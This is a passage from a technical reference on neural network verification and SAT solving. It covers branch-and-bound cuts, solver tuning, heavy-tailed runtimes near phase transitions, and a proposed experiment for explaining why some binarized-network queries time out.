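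When VeriStable was also fixing neurons, restarts increased the number of solved queries from 38 to 48. All 51 queries are unsatisfiable, so restarts helped it complete proofs, not find counterexamples. Gomes and colleagues' results might suggest less benefit for proofs, because they found heavy tails only on problems that had a solution. A different decision order can evidently lead to a much smaller search tree, or make better use of the clauses from earlier attempts. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it's unknown how much the times would vary between seeds.

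Which queries get stuck also depends on the verifier. Within the limit, MN-BaB solved 20 of the same 51 queries and αβ-CROWN solved 40, so αβ-CROWN missed at least eight that VeriStable solved. The three that VeriStable missed must still have been solvable, because Duong and colleagues had excluded every query that no verifier could answer. The comparison favours VeriStable, though, because the benchmark leaves out all the queries that αβ-CROWN or MN-BaB had solved quickly, including any that would have been hard for VeriStable.

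### Turning closed branches into cuts

A branch-and-bound verifier normally does not record why it closed a branch. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduced BICCOS, a method that turns each closed branch into a linear inequality, or "cut", and adds it to the rest of the search.

Let z be 1 if a neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the verifier closes a branch in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off, then at least one of them must be on for any input that violates the property:

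z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1

For a branch in which some neurons are on and others are off, the general form is

(sum of z over the "on" neurons) − (sum of z over the "off" neurons) ≤ (number of "on" neurons) − 1

This cut has the same content as a learned clause, but it can improve the bounds before the verifier has decided any of the neurons involved. A clause has no effect until the solver has ruled out all but one of its literals. The verifier computes bounds by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the calculation fast but also allows combinations that no real network could produce.

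To see how a cut helps, take two neurons whose sums s each lie between −2 and 2. For a neuron with output r, the relaxed constraints are

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ s,  r ≤ 2z,  r ≤ s + 2(1 − z)

If s = −1, the real output is 0, but the relaxed constraints also allow r = 0.5, with z = 0.25. Two such neurons could then have a total output as high as 1. Adding the cut z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1 removes the entire error without a decision on either neuron. Since r can't be negative, the last constraint limits each z to 0.5, so the cut forces both to be exactly 0.5, which makes both outputs 0.

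As with learned clauses, a cut that lists every decision on its branch is useless in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch already satisfies it. BICCOS therefore tries to strengthen each cut by removing neurons that weren't needed to close the branch. Removing six neurons out of ten makes the cut exclude 64 times as many combinations, and the cut can then apply in other parts of the tree. Before the main search, BICCOS also builds many shallow trees with different decisions, so that cuts from one tree can be useful in another.

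Earlier verifiers took their cuts from a general solver for integer programs. Zhou and colleagues point out that on a large network this solver may not return any cuts before the time limit. BICCOS gets its cuts from work the verifier already does. They report that it produces hundreds of useful cuts during a search and solves more queries than other leading verifiers, including on large image networks.

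BICCOS is now part of αβ-CROWN. In the comparison on the 2024 benchmarks, αβ-CROWN solved 155 of 200 queries on the Cifar100 benchmark and 183 of 200 on Tiny ImageNet. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses instead of cuts, solved 153 and 182. Neither approach has a clear advantage in these totals, but they don't compare cuts with clauses directly because the two programs differ in many other ways.

A verifier can also reuse conflicts learned in one query when it solves the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* reports that this made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. To help with a single stuck query, the verifier needs an easier related query with a larger input set, which may not exist.

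### Changing the settings

Sometimes a much simpler change is enough. The 2024 comparison included αβ-CROWN both with its default settings and with settings that its developers had adjusted for each benchmark, about ten parameters on average:

| Benchmark | Queries | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nn4sys | 194 | 8 | 194 |
| Meta Room | 100 | 0 | 98 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 113 | 186 |
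| Cifar100 | 200 | 142 | 155 |
| Cora | 360 | 158 | 158 |
| All 12 benchmarks | about 2,570 | 1,846 | 2,280 |

Tuning solved 434 more queries without any change to the networks or properties. Not all of these had been stuck in a long search. A verifier that solves none of 100 queries may be running out of memory or failing for some other technical reason. Still, the table shows that one program's failure with one set of options is not enough to call a query hard.

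Memory use was part of why NeuralSAT got stuck on networks with many outputs. A network with 100 classes has 99 wrong labels to rule out, and computing precise bounds for all of them took so much memory that runs often timed out. Duong and colleagues changed the newer version to process several outputs at once with less precise bounds. Looser bounds usually mean more branching, but the memory savings outweighed this, and the newer version solved 61 more queries on Cifar100 and Tiny ImageNet combined.

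The newer version also tries an integer programming solver first on small networks. This probably accounts for most of the improvement on Safe NLP, a benchmark of language networks, where the number of solved queries rose from 1,018 to 1,059.

For networks with few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neuron states. The ACAS Xu networks, which give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft, have five inputs, so halving every range produces only 32 smaller queries. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, and halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² queries. NeuralSAT chooses between the two kinds of splitting automatically.

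### Giving up early

If none of this works, it may be best to stop the query. Queries that time out can take up nearly all the running time in a hard batch. In the VeriStable experiment, the original NeuralSAT ran for about 44,200 seconds on 51 queries, of which 42,300 went on queries it never solved.

Kaulen and colleagues (2025) predict which runs will time out and stop them early. This reduced running time by 64% on average, with a comparable number of queries solved. Stopping a run early doesn't give an engineer the answer to a particular query, but it frees time for other attempts at it. The prediction also doesn't distinguish a hard query from an unlucky run. If VeriStable's results are typical, a restart with a different decision order is worth trying before abandoning the query.

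## Where the explanations predict different things

A timeout looks the same whatever caused it, so to find the cause, an engineer has to change one thing and run the query again. The table shows the response each explanation predicts for a query that has timed out once, such as the 60% query on Traffic 2, if that explanation alone accounts for the timeout. When cells in the same row begin with the same words, their predictions agree, so that change can't tell those explanations apart.

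| Change | Near the flip point | Unlucky search | Long proofs | Encoding | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | all runs slow | some runs fast | all runs slow | all runs slow | all runs slow |
| Threshold moved slightly | faster away from the flip | jumps without a pattern | faster away from the flip, but only above it | little change | little change |
| Stronger proof system | still slow | some runs fast | much faster | much faster | still slow |
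| New encoding | still slow | some runs fast | still slow, unless new variables shorten the proof | much faster | still slow |
| Retrained network | slow at a different threshold | some runs fast | depends on the new network's proofs | still slow, unless the formula shrinks | much faster |

Rerunning a solver with new random seeds separates bad luck from the other four explanations but doesn't separate those four from one another. Switching to a solver that reasons with inequalities tests a stronger proof system, but it also changes the encoding, because the solver needs inequalities as input. Comparing against a solver that has built-in neurons but learns ordinary clauses can separate these two effects, because it changes the encoding and keeps the proof system.

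Several explanations can also be true at once. If no image scores 60% in both classes, none scores 61%, and a proof for 60% also works for 61% once the solver has derived the weaker score constraints from the stronger ones. That takes few steps if the encoding has variables for the running counts. The shortest proof therefore can't get much longer as the threshold rises, and it should be longest just above the flip point. On that side, "near the flip point" and "long proofs" may describe the same difficulty. Below the flip point there is no proof to find, so the two explanations differ.

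### What the neural network experiments have tested

Most of the experiments on neural networks aimed to make verification faster, so they test the causes only indirectly.

No one seems to have published repeated runs, with new seeds, of a BNN query that a solver got stuck on. The 16 threads that Cheng and colleagues used come closest, but they weren't meant to test the effect of luck.

The 2017 timings for moved thresholds include a slow query in the middle of the range, but the thresholds are too far apart to show where the peak is. A timeout can also make a small increase in solving time look like a jump. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, one version of the aircraft query timed out at a confidence of 0.6, but a symmetric version finished at 0.6 in 6,914 seconds, only 9% longer than the 6,355 seconds it took at 0.7.

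*Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* gave the solver a head start by reusing work from a query with a different perturbation limit. Among pairs of unsatisfiable queries, this solved 170 that had timed out before. Those timeouts weren't permanent, but the solver had help from another run, so the result doesn't show that a new seed would have been enough. For pairs of satisfiable queries, the head start slowed the solver SYMPHONY with its default settings.

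Yang and colleagues compared stronger proof systems by testing different solvers against each other. Their results supported the encoding explanation for small robustness queries, because the solver with built-in neurons beat the one that used inequalities. In experiments that deliberately changed the encoding, the suspected cause, the effects were large, but the solver usually changed too.

The training experiments are the most direct test of a cause, and retraining made some networks thousands of times faster to verify. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports a similar result for ReLU networks. Verification took about 100 times as long for one network as for another with the same design but different training. Solve times depended more on how many neurons could still be either on or off than on the total number of neurons. These results don't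 explain why solve times differ between two thresholds on the same network.

### Run times near the hardest region and far from it

The predictions differ most between two explanations, bad luck and nearness to the flip point. If the solver is stuck because of bad luck, a new seed will probably fix it, whereas nearness to the flip point should make every seed slow.

Gomes, Fernández and colleagues found both patterns in the same family of random problems (*Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, 2005). Each problem has variables that can each take one of several values, and a list of forbidden pairs, such as variable 3 having value 5 while variable 8 has value 2. A problem with more forbidden pairs is more tightly constrained.

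In their main example, called model E, there are 17 variables with eight values each. That gives 136 pairs of variables and 136 × 64 = 8,704 pairs of values. The generator draws a fraction p of this number at random, with repetition, and forbids each pair it draws. A complete assignment contains one pair of values for each pair of variables, so a draw excludes it with probability 1/64. The average number of solutions is therefore

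8¹⁷ × (63/64)^(8,704p)

The flip from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable is near p = 0.25, where the formula gives an average of about three solutions. The table combines these averages with what Gomes and colleagues found for plain backtracking with random choices:

| p | Average number of solutions | Run times on one problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 × 10¹² | heavy tail |
| 0.07 | 2 × 10¹¹ | heavy tail |
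| 0.09 | 10¹⁰ | pattern changes |
| 0.19 | 11,000 | all runs long |
| 0.24 | 12 | all runs long |

They solved each problem at least 10,000 times and used more than 20 problems for each setting. They let every run finish, so no time limit cut off the tails of the runtime distributions, but this restricted them to small problems. All the problems had solutions.

The longest runs on some loosely constrained problems took longer than any on the tightly constrained ones. Gomes and colleagues attribute this to the subtrees the solver has to search after a wrong decision, which contain no solutions. In a loosely constrained problem, most of these subtrees are shallow, but an occasional deep one is enormous because few constraints cut the search short.

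They measured this for a problem with p = 0.07. With each extra level of depth, a dead subtree became about 46% less likely but cost four times as much to search. The branching model of unlucky runs turns these two numbers into a tail exponent:

α = 0.610 / ln 4 ≈ 0.44

Here 0.610 is the rate at which the probability falls per level. The exponent they measured directly from the run times was 0.443. For a problem from a second family, the model gave an exponent of 0.26, and the run times gave 0.27. Near the flip point, the depths no longer followed this exponential pattern. Gomes and Walsh explain that each decision there leaves a smaller but otherwise similar problem, so the search has to go deep.

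The pattern held across several solvers and in a second family of problems, model B, which fixes the number of constraints and the number of forbidden pairs in each. The solvers ranged from plain backtracking to ones that eliminate impossible values after every decision, and included a simplified version of Satz on SAT encodings. All of them had heavy tails on loosely constrained problems and lost them as the constraints tightened. For solvers that deduced more after each decision, this change happened closer to the flip point.

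If BNN queries behave the same way, luck and nearness to the flip point both explain slow queries, but at different thresholds. New seeds would help a slow query well below the flip point but do little for one close to it. The 60% query on Traffic 2 could be either kind, because nobody knows where its flip point is.

### Very hard problems in easy regions

A query can be slow without being near the flip point. In *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) generated large numbers of random formulas and solved each one with a backtracking procedure. Some were random 3-SAT formulas. The others, shown in the first three rows of the table, have clauses of varying length that average about 3.6 literals. The table counts branches of the search tree. It compares the worst formula at a low ratio of clauses to variables, where more than 99% of formulas were satisfiable, with the worst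 at the ratio where the median count was highest.

| Formulas | Worst case, almost all satisfiable | Worst case, highest median |
|---|---|---|
| 100 variables | 9,471 | 623 |
| 150 variables | 981,018 | 8,982 |
| 250 variables, better decision rule | 907,614 | 576 |
| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables | 98,996 | 1,238 |

The median difficulty followed the usual easy-hard-easy curve, but the hardest formulas were in the "easy" region. They were rare, especially in random 3-SAT, where Gent and Walsh generated 100,000 formulas at each ratio to find them. Gent and Walsh (1996) later reported the same behaviour in several other classes of formulas. Hogg and Williams had found something similar in graph colouring, where the hardest graphs had few connections and belonged to an otherwise easy group.

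A simplified version of the procedure needed 350,163,776 branches, about a week of computing, to solve one satisfiable formula with 100 variables. Gent and Walsh then shuffled the formula's clauses and renamed its variables. In more than half of the shuffled versions, the same procedure found a solution on the first branch. In the original run, the first decision was wrong, and the procedure used all but one of its branches to prove that no solution was consistent with that decision.

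That dead end had a short proof, with only two branches. But the full procedure needed a median of 1,497 branches on 500 shuffled versions of it, and ten or fewer on only 10% of them. The solver was unlucky in its decision and then in its search for a proof, so neither the flip point nor a lack of short proofs explains why this formula was hard.

Gent and Walsh also shuffled the worst 3-SAT formulas at each ratio. The work varied by four orders of magnitude between versions of the same formula at a ratio of 2, but by only one order of magnitude near the flip point. This agrees with the later finding that runs near the flip point are uniformly long.

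The 60% query was the slowest on both MNIST 1 and Traffic 2. Both instances could be these rare cases, but Cheng and colleagues posed only nine queries across the two networks. Two rare cases among nine queries would be very unlikely if they are as rare in BNNs as in random formulas.

### From backtracking to clause learning

These experiments used solvers without clause learning, so the numbers don't apply to current SAT solvers, though the general pattern may. Gomes and colleagues conjectured in 2005 that solvers with clause learning would show the same pattern on larger problems. In their results, the heavy tails reached closer to the flip point for stronger solvers, so luck may matter closer to the flip point for CDCL than it did for plain backtracking.

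Restarts make the pattern harder to see because they can turn a heavy tail into a mild one. Krüger and colleagues found long-tailed run times for Glucose and confirmed them with MiniSat, which shows that some variation remains despite restarts. But their formulas came from a competition and have no common threshold, so one can't sort them by distance from a flip point.

Many current solvers also use local search. Lorenz and Wörz list CaDiCaL and newer versions of CryptoMiniSat among them. Local search can find a satisfying input but can't prove that none exists, so it may speed up satisfiable queries and leave unsatisfiable ones as slow as before. Rerunning the 2017 queries with the newest CryptoMiniSat would therefore change the solver's algorithm as well as the seed.

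### An experiment that would separate the views

The following experiment is this reference's own proposal, not a published study. It would repeat the two-class queries of Cheng and colleagues with many more thresholds and seeds.

Traffic 2 is the obvious network to use. If its weights are no longer available, one can train a new network of the same shape on the German traffic-sign images, using 784 pixels of three bits each. Starting with MNIST 1 would take less computation. Its answer changes at a threshold between 60 and 90 out of 100, so testing 31 thresholds covers the range.

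On Traffic 2, varying the threshold from 40% to 95% in steps of one percentage point gives 56 queries. Counting the signals where the two classes' weights differ narrows down the flip point before any solver runs.

*The solvers.* There are four set-ups:

- CryptoMiniSat on ordinary clauses
- the same solver and clauses with restarts switched off
- CryptoMiniSat-BNN, which has built-in neurons
- RoundingSat, which reasons with inequalities

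The first and third share most of their code, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the encoding than comparing CaDiCaL with CryptoMiniSat-BNN does. Local search should be off in all four.

Each set-up runs each query with at least 100 seeds, using a single thread and up to 24 hours per run. Each run also shuffles the variables and constraints, in case changing the seed alone has too little effect. If one run in 100 is fast, there is a 63% chance that 100 seeds will include a fast one, so the slowest thresholds should get 300 seeds or more. With 100 seeds throughout, there are 22,400 runs, which would take about 61 years of processor time if every run reached the limit. *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* used 80 years. On 1,000 cores, the runs would take just over three weeks at most, if there is enough memory.

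For each query and set-up, the analysis plots a survival curve, which shows the share of runs still unfinished after each amount of time. Timeouts stay in the data. If a run stops early for another reason, such as running out of memory, the standard Kaplan–Meier method counts it until that moment. Suppose 20 of 100 runs have finished and one then runs out of memory. That leaves 79 runs, so when the next one finishes, the curve falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × 78/79 ≈ 0.79. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line.

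The shape of the tail isn't enough to distinguish the explanations, because restarts can turn a power law into an exponential, and the 2005 experiments also found exponential tails near the flip point. The fastest runs are more informative. With an exponential distribution that starts at zero, the fastest of 100 runs takes about one seventieth of the median time. If all runs are similarly long, the fastest should be much closer to the median.

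Each view then expects something different:

| View | Slow thresholds | What the runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Near the flip point | on both sides of the flip | all runs are long, with every solver |
| Unlucky search | scattered, and different for each solver | some runs are very short, and the tail gets heavier without restarts |
| Long proofs | above the flip, longest next to it | no clause-learning run beats a certain minimum, but RoundingSat may |
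| Encoding | wherever the clause version is slow | CryptoMiniSat-BNN and RoundingSat are both fast |
| Trained network | a wide range | all solvers are slow, but fast on a retrained network |

Testing the last row requires a second network of the same design, trained with a penalty on high neuron thresholds. Its flip point will probably differ, so the test should compare thresholds at the same distance from each network's flip point, not at the same percentage.

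The result may well be a mixture, such as heavy tails without restarts at 45% and uniformly long runs close to the flip. The least informative outcome would be a wide band of thresholds where every run times out. That would show neither where in the band the flip lies nor whether the solvers were missing images that exist or failing to finish long proofs.
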